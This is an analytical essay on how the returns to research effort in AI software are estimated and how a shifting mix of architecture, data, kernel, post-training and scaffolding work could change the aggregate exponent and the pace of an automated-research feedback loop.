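# How a changing mix of AI research work could alter the returns to research effort

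## What does the returns exponent measure, and why does its value matter?

The returns exponent, which economists usually write as r and call the returns to research effort, relates research effort to technological progress. For AI software, it is the number of times efficiency doubles when the research effort behind the software doubles. If r = 2, doubling the effort eventually makes the software four times as efficient. If r = 0.5, doubling the effort eventually makes it about 40 percent more efficient.

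The exponent r has drawn attention lately because AI systems now do some of the research that improves them. According to figures from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, cited in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), AI wrote over 80 percent of the code that the company approved in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025. If AI came to do all of the research, each improvement in software would enlarge the research workforce, which would then improve the software again. In the standard model, this loop speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

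Forecasters usually put a single value of r, the aggregate exponent, into such a model to cover all AI software research. That research includes quite different kinds of work, and AI is taking over some of them earlier than others. If this shifts the research mix (the share of effort that goes to each kind of work), an exponent estimated from past data may no longer describe the research that AI then does.

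### Efficiency, effort and the five activities

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define software efficiency, A, by the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability. When that requirement halves, A doubles. Their example is GPT-2, a language model from 2019. By 2026, researchers could match its accuracy at predicting text in about one seven-hundredth of the training time, a gain of between nine and ten doublings in seven years. Other authors measure software efficiency by the computing power needed to run a finished model. The two measures need not move together, and improvements in them affect research differently. If a model needs less computing power to run, a company can run more copies of it on the same chips, whereas if training needs less computing power, the company can train a better model.

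Research effort, R, combines human researchers, the research labour of AI systems, and experimental compute, which is the computing power a company spends on research trials rather than on the final training run. To combine these inputs, Cunningham and colleagues average their growth rates, weighting each by its share of research spending. This follows ordinary cost theory. If a company spends its money well, another dollar would bring the same progress from any input, and each input's share of the budget then equals its weight in producing the result. Suppose a company spends two-thirds of its research budget on experiments and one-third on salaries. If it triples its experimental compute and doubles its staff, R rises by a factor of about 2.6.

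Researchers spend this effort on five activities. Architecture work changes the neural network's structure so that the same amount of training yields a more capable model. Data work finds, filters and generates the material a model learns from. Kernel work speeds up the low-level code that runs on the chips without changing what it computes. Post-training continues a model's training after the main run, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from whether it succeeded. Scaffolding work builds the tools, prompts and control code that surround a finished model and improve its performance. The aggregate exponent pools all five activities, and published estimates do not include a separate exponent for each.

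### The research law

Most estimates of r rest on an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for innovation in the whole economy:

dA/dt = θ R^λ A^(1−β)

The left side of the equation is the speed at which software efficiency improves, and the constant θ (theta) only sets the scale. The exponent λ (lambda) captures duplicated work. Researchers working at the same time partly repeat one another's efforts, so doubling R multiplies the speed of progress by 2^λ, which is less than 2 whenever λ is below 1. The exponent β (beta) captures ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, θ R^λ A^(−β), so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β if effort stays the same. With β = 1, once efficiency has doubled, the same staff and chips produce half the previous growth rate.

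The returns exponent, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when efficiency grows at a steady percentage rate. For that rate to stay constant, R^λ must grow as fast as A^β, so A grows in proportion to R^(λ/β). For each doubling of efficiency to arrive as quickly as the last, effort must therefore grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), which is 1.6 at r = 1.4 and 2.4 at r = 0.8. Under the same steady-growth assumption, r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R.

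So far R has grown because companies hired people and bought chips. But if AI systems did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling A would double the research labour those chips supply, so R would grow in proportion to A. Chan and colleagues write this as R = kA, with k a constant, and substitute it into the law, which makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). As efficiency rises, the growth rate then rises if λ is larger than β (r above 1), falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal (r = 1).

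Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates this with a toy case. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the workforce keeps doubling. If the second doubling instead takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in six weeks, and if the requirement keeps rising by half each time, every later doubling is faster still. Progress slows down or speeds up depending on whether the required work more than doubles or less than doubles at each step. That work is multiplied by 2^(1/r) each time, which equals 2 when r = 1. In the first case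 r is about 0.6, and in the second it is about 1.7.

Much of the argument depends on the step R = kA, which is easier to defend for some improvements than for others. When a model becomes cheaper to run, the number of copies rises in proportion. When training becomes cheaper, the company gets a more capable model, and R = kA then holds only if the effective number of researchers rises linearly with the gain, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. The number could rise faster or slower than that. In a 2025 post for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill point out that any number of copies of GPT-2 would do little for research, and that the returns to intelligence might be extremely high. The step also leaves out experimental compute, and a shortage of it would lower the effective exponent.

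### The published estimates

Every estimate of r compares growth in some measure of output with growth in some measure of input. Both are hard to observe, and the estimate depends heavily on which proxies are used.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured input by counting published papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. For output they had only an average growth rate of software efficiency in each field, so they assumed constant progress and used Bayesian inference, which starts from a broad range of plausible values and narrows it using data. The central estimates are between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. But the 90 percent intervals are very wide. Chan and colleagues list them as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last, for language models, is entirely above 1.

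Papers are a poor proxy for research effort at companies that train models and publish little, so Ho and Whitfill also estimated effort directly at OpenAI from late 2022 to 2025. Spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, and they gave compute a weight of two-thirds. Software efficiency roughly tripled each year. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of the combined effort gives an exponent, r, of about 0.96. Their other method puts r for language models near 1.9.

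Both methods miss contributions from researchers outside the group they count. Language models use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to computer vision, but a count of language-processing papers leaves out the vision researchers. The OpenAI figures leave out the academics whose ideas the company uses. Ho and Whitfill suspect that academic staff and compute grow more slowly than those at companies. If so, a complete count would show effort growing more slowly, and the estimate of r would be higher.

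The earlier estimates in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* use the number of distinct authors who published on a subject as the input. For computer vision, the output is training efficiency, and Forethought reports the result as a median of 1.4, with a 5th percentile of 0.8 and a 95th percentile of 2.4. The medians for reinforcement learning, linear programming, and programs that solve logical satisfiability problems are also above 1. Epoch AI acknowledges that the method is weak because it amounts to updating on a single data point per field.

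The data are better for chess, because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, record how much playing strength each change adds and how many tests they run. This gives a real time series for both research effort and its results. Epoch AI converted the gains in strength into the extra computing time that would have produced the same gains and found r = 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is a little more than one standard error below the threshold of 1. Epoch AI gives the chess figure the most weight because its data are the best, while Forethought relies more on the vision figure because chess engines are further from frontier AI. Returns evidently differ a great deal from one kind of research to another. Epoch AI puts the exponent for the whole United States economy at about 0.25, against 0.32 in the study that it replicated, and Forethought cites values of 5 to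 7 for computing hardware, which it thinks may be somewhat too high.

A second report, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), reaches a median of 1.2 by adjusting the vision estimate five times. The first adjustment doubles the estimate from 1.4 to 2.8 because, Forethought argues, more efficient training also produces more capable models. The second raises it to about 4 to account for post-training and scaffolding, which the vision data do not cover. The other three lower it: to 3 because experimental compute no longer grows in the scenario, to 1.7 because researchers can no longer pick the easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns should worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits. Forethought then sets an uncertainty range of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The final figure's closeness to the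 starting one means little, because the adjustments almost tripled the number and then cut it by more than two-thirds, and Forethought acknowledges that some of the factors are rough guesses.

Cunningham and colleagues use a simple calculation, dividing the log of yearly growth in efficiency by the log of yearly growth in research effort. They estimate that pre-training efficiency grows threefold a year. They also assume threefold growth in effort, because staff at the leading companies have grown two- to threefold a year and chips about 3.3-fold. The exponent is then ln 3 / ln 3 = 1. They give no uncertainty interval, but their survey of measurements suggests how wide one would be. It includes yearly efficiency gains of 1.5-fold for small-scale pre-training, 2.5-fold for frontier-scale pre-training, and tenfold for the whole software stack. If effort still grows threefold a year, these gains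 imply exponents of about 0.4, 0.8 and 2.1.

Another problem with this calculation is that its output covers only pre-training efficiency, while its input covers the growth of all staff and all chips. Someone who works on scaffolding adds to the measured effort, but their achievements aren't included in the result. If a company moved people from pre-training to post-training, its returns would appear to fall on this measure, even if everyone were as productive as before.

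The input also leaves out research by AI systems, because no company publishes what it spends on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues mention this and conclude that R is probably growing much faster now than their figure allows. They leave AI labour out anyway because they judge that it is still a small part of spending. The formula also assumes steady growth. That describes the past, but they do not expect it to continue under a strong feedback loop.

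Growth in computing power probably biases nearly all of these estimates upward. It was rapid throughout the period the AI data cover, and Chan and colleagues note that some software advances, such as the transformer architecture behind today's language models, pay off mainly at large scale. Part of the progress attributed to research may therefore have come from more computing power, and r would be lower if computing power stood still. Most of the estimates also leave out post-training and scaffolding, which biases them downward. I would not read the clustering of central values between 1 and 1.4 as agreement among independent measurements, since several of them share data, and the choice of proxy alone can move r across the threshold.

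Forecasters still have to choose a value. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates over the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and hold both fixed while efficiency rises. Forethought draws a starting r from its distribution for each simulated future, and about 60 percent of the futures start with r above 1. It then lowers r by a constant amount with every doubling until software reaches its limits. The decline depends only on the distance to those limits. Forethought does not separate pre-training from post-training, and its simulation does not account for which activity the automated researchers are pursuing.

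### What a small difference in r does to the timetable

Suppose AI has fully automated software research, computing power stays fixed, and R grows in step with A. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(β−λ) = 2^(β(1−r)) times as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, roughly the recent pace of software progress. Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. The table shows how long they take, mainly for β = 1, which is close to the average that Chan and colleagues use.

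| Returns exponent r | Each doubling against the last (β = 1) | Length of the tenth doubling (β = 1) | Ten doublings (β = 1) | Ten doublings (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 24% shorter | 11 days | 17 months | 34 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.3 months | 26 months | 39 months |
| 1.0 | the same | 4.5 months | 45 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 16 months | 91 months | 53 months |

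With β = 1, a thousandfold gain takes a little over two years if r is 1.2 and more than seven and a half if r is 0.8. Both values are well inside most of the published intervals. At r = 1.4 the last few doublings take almost no time, which is why Chan and colleagues estimate about 17 months for nine doublings. By then, on their figures, progress would be more than ten times as fast as it is today.

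As the last column shows, r alone does not determine the timetable. It determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, while β determines how strongly. Forethought's median assumptions correspond to β = 0.25, which shrinks the gap between the best and worst rows from 74 months to 19. The data provide little evidence about which value is right. Ho and Whitfill concede that their separate estimates of λ are unrealistic, because a λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers immediately more than doubles the pace, whereas duplicated work would make it less than double. They hope that the ratio is more reliable than the separate estimates of its parts.

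The months in the table also scale with the length of the first doubling. In Forethought's median case, full automation immediately speeds up software progress eightfold. Applying that speedup to the 4.5 months would divide every entry by about eight. For the same reason, an r below 1 need not mean slow progress. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about thirtyfold in under a year. All of these calculations may also fail at very large amounts of effort for reasons unrelated to the mix, such as limits on how much research can proceed in parallel.

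The exponent also matters before full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would become a self-sustaining acceleration, continuing even with human labour and computing power held fixed. Their condition depends on the product of r and two other quantities: how much research effort rises when models become more capable, and how much more capable models become when software efficiency rises. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. With r = 1, one additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Their rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, so on these numbers AI progress is not yet self-sustaining. At r = 0.8, the requirement would rise to about 19 percent. At r = 1.7, a value inside all three of Ho and Whitfill's intervals, 9 percent would be enough.

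## What kinds of research improve AI software, and do their returns differ?

The five activities differ in the resources one trial takes, how soon the researcher sees the result, whether a small test predicts what happens at full scale, and how much room for improvement is left. All four differences affect the exponent. When trials are quick and take few resources, extra effort produces tested improvements sooner. Improvements eventually stop at a ceiling, however much effort goes in.

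Direct measurements are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power on experiments in 2024 and 10 percent on final training runs, but they say the make-up of those experiments is unclear. The costs and times below for kernel, scaffolding and post-training work are therefore rough inferences from the nature of the work. Published experiments support only the entries for architecture and data.

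| Activity | Typical project | Cost of one trial | Time to a result | Does a small test predict full scale? | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Speed up the routine that multiplies matrices | Minutes on one or a few chips | Minutes | Usually, on the same kind of chip | Near: the chip's top speed |
| Scaffolding | Let a model run its own code and fix the errors | Running a finished model on a set of tasks | Hours | Often, but a new model may need different scaffolding | Unknown |
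| Post-training | Train a model on tasks with automatic grading | Further training of an existing model, small or very large | Hours to weeks | Often not | Unknown |
| Architecture | Change how the network relates distant words | Training small models of several sizes | Days, then months to confirm | Often not | None obvious |
| Data | Filter web text more carefully | Training small models on old and new text | Hours to days | Uncertain | None obvious, but text can run short |

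A kernel engineer might rewrite a routine so that the chip spends less time waiting for data from memory. To test the change, the engineer runs both versions on the same input, compares the times and checks that the outputs match. A speedup on one chip usually carries over to thousands, except where the chips must exchange data. But kernels are already close to their limit. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel that runs at 50 percent efficiency can gain at most a factor of two. More engineers can't raise that limit, so the exponent for kernel work must fall towards zero even if it is high today. New chips raise the limit, but most uses of r assume a fixed stock of chips.

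Scaffolding work involves no training, so a small team can compare many variants quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give scaffolding as an example of work that takes few resources to verify, and architecture as an example of work that takes many. Kernel and scaffolding work are the clearest cases of fast-feedback activities, whose results researchers can check quickly and with few resources. It is harder to tell how much scaffolding can improve performance, because it brings out abilities a model already has, and nobody knows how much of that ability goes unused today.

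In post-training, a researcher can start every trial from the same pre-trained model instead of repeating a full training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. But post-training has itself become a large undertaking. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 needed less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training on a smaller model.

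Small tests can also mislead. Training on human judgements of a model's answers now matters a great deal, as does training a model to reason at length before it answers. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho thinks both would plausibly have been a waste of time on models as small as GPT-2.

Early trials of a new architecture can take little compute. The inventors of the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight chips (Barnett 2025, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*). Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues ran their final comparison of several designs in three days, also on eight chips (2025, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*). Confirming the result takes more compute. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pre-train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas that look good at small scale disappoint at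 large scale. An idea that does little for a small model, or even harms it, may also help a large one, and a company that tests only small models will discard it. Chan and colleagues hope that better extrapolation methods will make small tests more informative.

Data work also needs a training run for each trial, though a small one is often enough to compare two collections of text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, used at most 10^19 arithmetic operations per run, less than a thousandth of the 1.3 × 10^22 that Gundlach and colleagues take as the budget of a notable model in 2023. Data quality has no limit like a chip's top speed, but the raw material can run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the present pace of progress past 2028. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence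 explosion* (2026) is sceptical that shortages would keep AI progress from accelerating, but concedes that they would slow it down.

### Architecture gains that grow with scale

The best evidence on any single activity concerns architecture. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Cunningham and colleagues take their figure of threefold yearly growth from this study. Gundlach and colleagues later tried to find out which innovations produced the gain.

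Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that swap out one component of a model and measure the effect. Starting from a small Transformer, they varied the activation function, the encoding of word order, the normalisation of the model's internal signals, the optimiser and the learning rate schedule. For each version, they recorded how much computing power it needed to reach a fixed accuracy at predicting unseen text. Most changes reduced this by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text word by word, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even after adding published estimates for three things they had not tested, they reached a gain of only about 76-fold, roughly 290 times smaller than 22,000.

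They then looked for the missing gains at larger scales. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already separated innovations that help at every scale from innovations that pay off disproportionately when a developer has a lot of computing power. To test the idea on language models, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs, Transformers with modern components and Transformers with components from around 2017, each in a range of sizes up to about 20 or 30 million parameters. In each family the error above an irreducible minimum fell as a power of the computing power, C:

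error ∝ C^(−α)

The fitted exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the older Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. With more computing power, the two Transformers improve at nearly the same rate, so the newer components save about the same proportion of computing power at any size. The LSTM improves more slowly, so the Transformer's advantage over it grows with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM to reach a loose accuracy target and 29 times less to reach a stricter one. The exponents imply that this advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in computing power. Extrapolating to computing budgets typical of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage.

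Gundlach and colleagues found one more gain that depends on scale, which came from correcting a rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues published the rule in 2020, and Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 in work known by the name of their model, Chinchilla. The original rule was wrong partly because Kaplan and colleagues had worked with small models. The correction was worth a factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale, and all other changes together contributed a factor of 2.6. Multiplying these by the Transformer's gain gives a total of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023. Counted in doublings, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total gain, and the Transformer alone for 72 percent.

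The total is uncertain. Gundlach and colleagues ran their experiments at computing budgets several powers of ten below those of 2023 and extrapolated from the fitted lines. When they varied the gap between the two values of α by 25 percent and kept the measured results at the small end fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The figures have also changed between versions of the paper, and Epoch AI quoted 2.23-fold a year from an earlier one. Researchers have also put far more work into tuning large Transformers than large LSTMs, so the LSTM might do better with the same amount of tuning. The finding that scale-dependent changes supply most of the gain is more robust, since it held for every variation of α that Gundlach and colleagues tried.

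This finding affects what should count as research output when estimating the returns exponent, r. Suppose that every year a company trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer, in which only part of the network processes each word, and changes only the size of the training run. The design's efficiency appears to grow by about 63 percent a year relative to an LSTM, but stays at a constant two times that of an ordinary Transformer. Counting the 63 percent as research output would bias r upward, because that growth came from buying more chips. The bias is probably large for architecture, where most of the measured gain depends on scale.

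Gains in AI software also arrive unevenly. If the Transformer supplied 72 percent of a decade's gains, the estimated average return depends mostly on whether the period studied includes it. A series that starts in 2018 would give a much lower exponent than one that starts in 2012, even if researchers' productivity had not changed.

Studies of model performance, as distinct from efficiency, also find a large role for scale. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) analysed 809 models released between 2022 and 2025 and attributed 80 to 90 percent of the performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Among less capable models, they found that a developer's own techniques matter more. Thompson also co-wrote the Gundlach paper, so the two studies are not fully independent. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes 60 to 95 percent of performance gains in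 earlier years to computing power and larger datasets, and 5 to 40 percent to new algorithms.

### Data or algorithms?

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data, and their test would have made it hard to detect gains from better data. They trained models on one collection of web text and measured how well each model predicted more text from the same collection. Better text can make a model more useful without improving its score on that test. They cite a study in which most historical web collections were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, with a claimed factor of ten for the best new collection.

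Until recently, the case that data matters more than algorithms rested on indirect arguments. Beren Millidge made it in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Ho finds it largely persuasive. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not that different. Meanwhile, companies have moved from training on raw web pages to training on heavily processed and often synthetic text, and they spend a great deal on it. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion by August 2025.

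Synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, can save a great deal of computing power. Ho's example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the abilities of the model it learned from and needed 3 percent of the computing power to train. Part of that saving comes from not counting the computing power used to train the larger model. Ho is also not convinced that these methods explain the pace of progress, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models still found very fast progress.

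Patel and Han compared the gains from better data with the gains from better model recipes. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published recipe and one public text collection, starting with GPT-2 and a collection of pages linked from Reddit, and trained small models using combinations of the two. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. For models trained with 10^19 operations, six years of better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency (1.51-fold per year), and six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain (1.24-fold per year).

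The recipe figure roughly agrees with what Gundlach and colleagues found for changes since the Transformer. It also fits Steven Byrnes's impression, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 have given perhaps a tenfold gain. Byrnes wrote the post very quickly and described himself as far from an expert, so his estimate adds little weight. Still, the agreement makes it hard to believe that architecture tweaks produced most of the gains since 2019.

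The data figure is less certain. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully chosen text, but Patel and Han think a large model may do better with as much text as possible, even if most of it is poor. Their benchmarks favor clean English prose, and they expect tests of coding or problem-solving would have given quite different numbers. They also warn against dismissing model research, whose main achievement, in their view, was making very large training runs possible. A change that stops a large run from breaking down produces no savings in a small experiment.

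Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent, because a model that adds an effect for each explains 88 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. Measured in computing power, however, the gains overlap heavily. The 2025 recipe and data together gave 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. Once the data had improved, the better recipe increased the total gain by only about a quarter. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the combined gain was also smaller than the product of the separate gains. An activity's measured contribution therefore depends on what the other activities have already achieved and on the order in which they are counted.

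### Pre-training and the whole stack

Pre-training is only part of AI software, and estimates for the rest are weaker. The 2024 estimate of threefold growth a year covers pre-training alone. Its 95 percent interval, recalculated with newer data, runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold. For the whole stack, Cunningham and colleagues list two figures. One is 3.5-fold, from a 2025 study by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, although Epoch AI lists the same study at threefold and describes it as mostly about pre-training. The other is tenfold, Ho's best guess after reviewing the literature, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

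Dividing the yearly improvement of the whole stack by that of pre-training is not a reliable way to estimate what post-training contributes. If pre-training triples efficiency each year and the whole stack improves tenfold, everything else contributes about 3.3-fold a year. If the whole stack improves 3.5-fold, everything else contributes less than 1.2-fold. Other estimates in Ho's list give central values of 6-fold to 20-fold for models in which pre-training still dominates, so the gap between the 3-fold and 10-fold estimates may reflect different methods more than different activities.

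Attempts to measure post-training on its own go back at least to 2023, when Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas published *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They estimated how much extra training compute would have brought the same improvement as each technique, and they included scaffolding as well as further training. By Epoch AI's summary, a single technique was usually equivalent to multiplying training compute by 5 to 30. These are rough estimates for individual techniques, not a yearly rate of improvement. They also can't safely be multiplied together, because later experiments found that the gains from different pre-training techniques overlap.

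In 2025 Ho and Berg estimated that the shift to early reasoning models improved results on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, and MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would have. They judged the improvement on some benchmarks to be as large as the Transformer's, though by Gundlach and colleagues' figures the Transformer's gain ranges from 8-fold to 352-fold, depending on scale.

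Reasoning models also need much more computing power to answer each question. In the feedback loop, this means a fixed stock of chips can run fewer AI researchers, so a tenfold gain in training efficiency does not mean a tenfold larger workforce. Anthropic has published a figure of threefold per year for post-training, but Ho points out that the company calls it informal and gives no reasoning.

Kernel work hardly appears in these numbers because most researchers measure efficiency by counting the arithmetic operations that training requires, and a faster kernel performs the same operations in less time. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible, does reward faster kernels. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, by a member of the Gundlach team, reports that most of the contest's time savings come from using fewer operations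 and that other software gains look minor by comparison. Progress with the data and model size held fixed came to about 1.6-fold a year. A small contest model is a poor guide to training on thousands of chips, where much of the engineering goes into moving data between machines.

Kernels may matter more for running models than for training them. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis in which the price of a given level of performance fell 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. They attribute part of the drop to better hardware and a substantial part to software, but do not say how much came from kernels.

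### Contribution, rate and exponent

An activity can have a large past contribution, a high present rate of gain or a high exponent without having the others. The past contribution is the total number of doublings the activity has produced, and the present rate is the number it produces per year. The exponent also depends on how quickly effort on the activity has been growing.

One kind of research can improve efficiency much faster than another and still have lower returns to effort. Suppose, using invented numbers, that post-training improves efficiency threefold a year while the effort behind it grows tenfold a year. Its exponent is log 3 / log 10, or about 0.48. Suppose also that kernel work improves efficiency by only 20 percent a year, but effort on it grows by just 10 percent. Its exponent is about 1.9. Doubling effort again would then improve efficiency 1.4-fold in post-training and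 3.7-fold in kernel work. But if the kernels already run at half the chip's top speed, they can improve by at most a factor of two.

Architecture research has made the largest measured contribution, but most of it came from the Transformer in 2017, and more recent changes have brought much smaller gains. Post-training may well be producing the fastest gains now, but spending on it has probably risen fastest too. These observations are not enough to estimate the exponent on research effort for either kind of work.

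Patel and Han's results come closest to comparing the returns to data and recipes, because they measured both in the same experiment. If effort on the two had grown equally fast, the exponent for data would be about 1.9 times the exponent for recipes. If effort on recipes had tripled each year while effort on data grew ninefold, the exponents would be about equal, and if data effort had grown even faster, the exponent for recipes would be larger. Companies now pay large sums for data, which makes rapid growth plausible, but no one has published figures over time that would settle it.

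The published estimates of r pool these activities. Estimating an exponent for just one of them would require two series covering the same years. The effort series would combine the staff, AI labour and experimental compute devoted to the activity. The output series would track the efficiency gained from that activity, with the others and the scale of training held fixed. Patel and Han have in effect produced small-scale output series for data and for recipes, by training models with old and new versions of each. The effort series is missing, and it would have to come mostly from companies that do not publish how they divide their researchers and chips.

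Even with both series, the credit would be hard to divide. Reinforcement learning on language models began to work partly because, as Millidge observes, the pre-trained models had become good enough to solve some of the tasks beforehand. If they had solved none, they would have earned no reward to learn from. A post-training series would attribute the whole gain to post-training, although years of data work had made it possible.

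The available evidence still favours different exponents for different kinds of research. Estimates differ between whole fields, such as chess engines and language models, but this is weak support because different proxies may explain part of the spread. Ceilings are a stronger reason, since a kernel close to a chip's top speed cannot have the same future returns as an activity with orders of magnitude still to gain. Architecture gains have also depended on growth in computing power. Ho suspects that this bottleneck applies less to data, and he raises the possibility that better practice environments for reinforcement learning could sustain rapid progress without larger training runs. No experiment has tested this at the frontier, so the order of the exponents is unknown except in the extreme case of a kernel near its speed limit.

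## How do the returns of separate activities combine into one exponent?

The research law for AI software as a whole can also describe a single activity. Activity i then has its own software efficiency A_i, its own effort R_i and its own exponents:

dA_i/dt = θ_i R_i^(λ_i) A_i^(1−β_i)

The activity's returns exponent is r_i = λ_i/β_i, and on a steady path its efficiency grows r_i times as fast as the effort behind it.

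### The aggregation formula

Two more quantities link these separate exponents to the aggregate exponent. The first is an activity's pass-through, p_i, the percentage rise in overall software efficiency when that activity's efficiency rises by 1 percent. The growth rate of overall efficiency is therefore the sum, over all activities, of each activity's pass-through times the growth rate of its efficiency.

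The other is the activity's share of research spending, s_i. The spending weights that Cunningham and colleagues apply to inputs work for activities too, so total effort grows at the spending-weighted mean of the growth rates of effort on each one. If g_i is the growth rate of effort on activity i, dividing growth in efficiency by growth in effort gives

aggregate exponent = Σ p_i r_i g_i / Σ s_i g_i

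This formula is derived from Cunningham and colleagues' definitions, but they do not state it themselves. The worked examples that follow use invented exponents.

When effort grows equally fast on every activity, the growth rates g_i cancel, and because spending shares always sum to one, the formula reduces to Σ p_i r_i. This is a weighted average of the separate exponents r_i only if the pass-throughs p_i also sum to one.

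### Average or sum?

How the returns combine depends on how gains in one activity affect the whole. Suppose a training run has two stages that each take half of the chip time. If researchers make one stage 1 percent more efficient, the whole run becomes about half a percent more efficient, so each stage has a pass-through of one-half. Cunningham and colleagues write this case as 1/A = 1/A_1 + 1/A_2, where A is the efficiency of the whole run and A_1 and A_2 are the efficiencies of the stages. Each stage's pass-through equals its share of the chip time, so the pass-throughs sum to one. The shares shift when one stage improves faster than the other, but the examples below hold them constant.

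If instead one activity halves the number of operations a training run needs and another halves the time a chip takes per operation, the run takes a quarter of the chip time. The gains multiply in full, so each pass-through is one and the exponents add.

Suppose two activities have exponents of 0.5 and 1.5, and effort grows equally in both. The aggregate exponent is 1.0 if each pass-through is one-half and 2.0 if each is one. Unlike an average, a sum can exceed the highest exponent that goes into it, so five activities with exponents of 0.3 each would together reach 1.5 if their gains multiplied in full.

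The experiments described earlier fall between the two cases. In Patel and Han's experiment, the combined gain from better data and better model recipes had about 72 percent as many doublings as the product of the separate gains. If the overlap reduced both contributions in the same proportion, each pass-through was about 0.7, and the two summed to about 1.4. In the ablations by Gundlach and colleagues, the corresponding figure was about 67 percent. Both experiments used small models and covered only pre-training, so they provide little evidence about how scaffolding or post-training gains combine with the rest.

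Whether the aggregate exponent is an average or a sum affects how to interpret any future estimate for a single activity. Suppose the aggregate is about 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume. The five activities' exponents then average about 1 if the aggregate is their average, but about 0.2 if it is their sum. An exponent of 0.2 for post-training would look very low in the first case and ordinary in the second.

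### When effort on one activity grows faster

In this example, two activities each have a pass-through of one-half and receive half of the research budget. The low-return activity has an exponent of 0.5 and the high-return activity has an exponent of 1.5. Growth rates are in logs, so growth of 1 a year means a 2.7-fold rise and growth of 3 a year a 20-fold rise.

| Growth in effort, low-return activity | Growth in effort, high-return activity | Growth in total effort | Growth in software efficiency | Aggregate exponent |
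|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

The aggregate exponent moves from 1.0 to 0.75 or 1.25 because the distribution of effort changes, even though each activity's own exponent stays the same. Anyone who estimated the exponent from the totals alone would wrongly conclude that AI research had become less or more productive.

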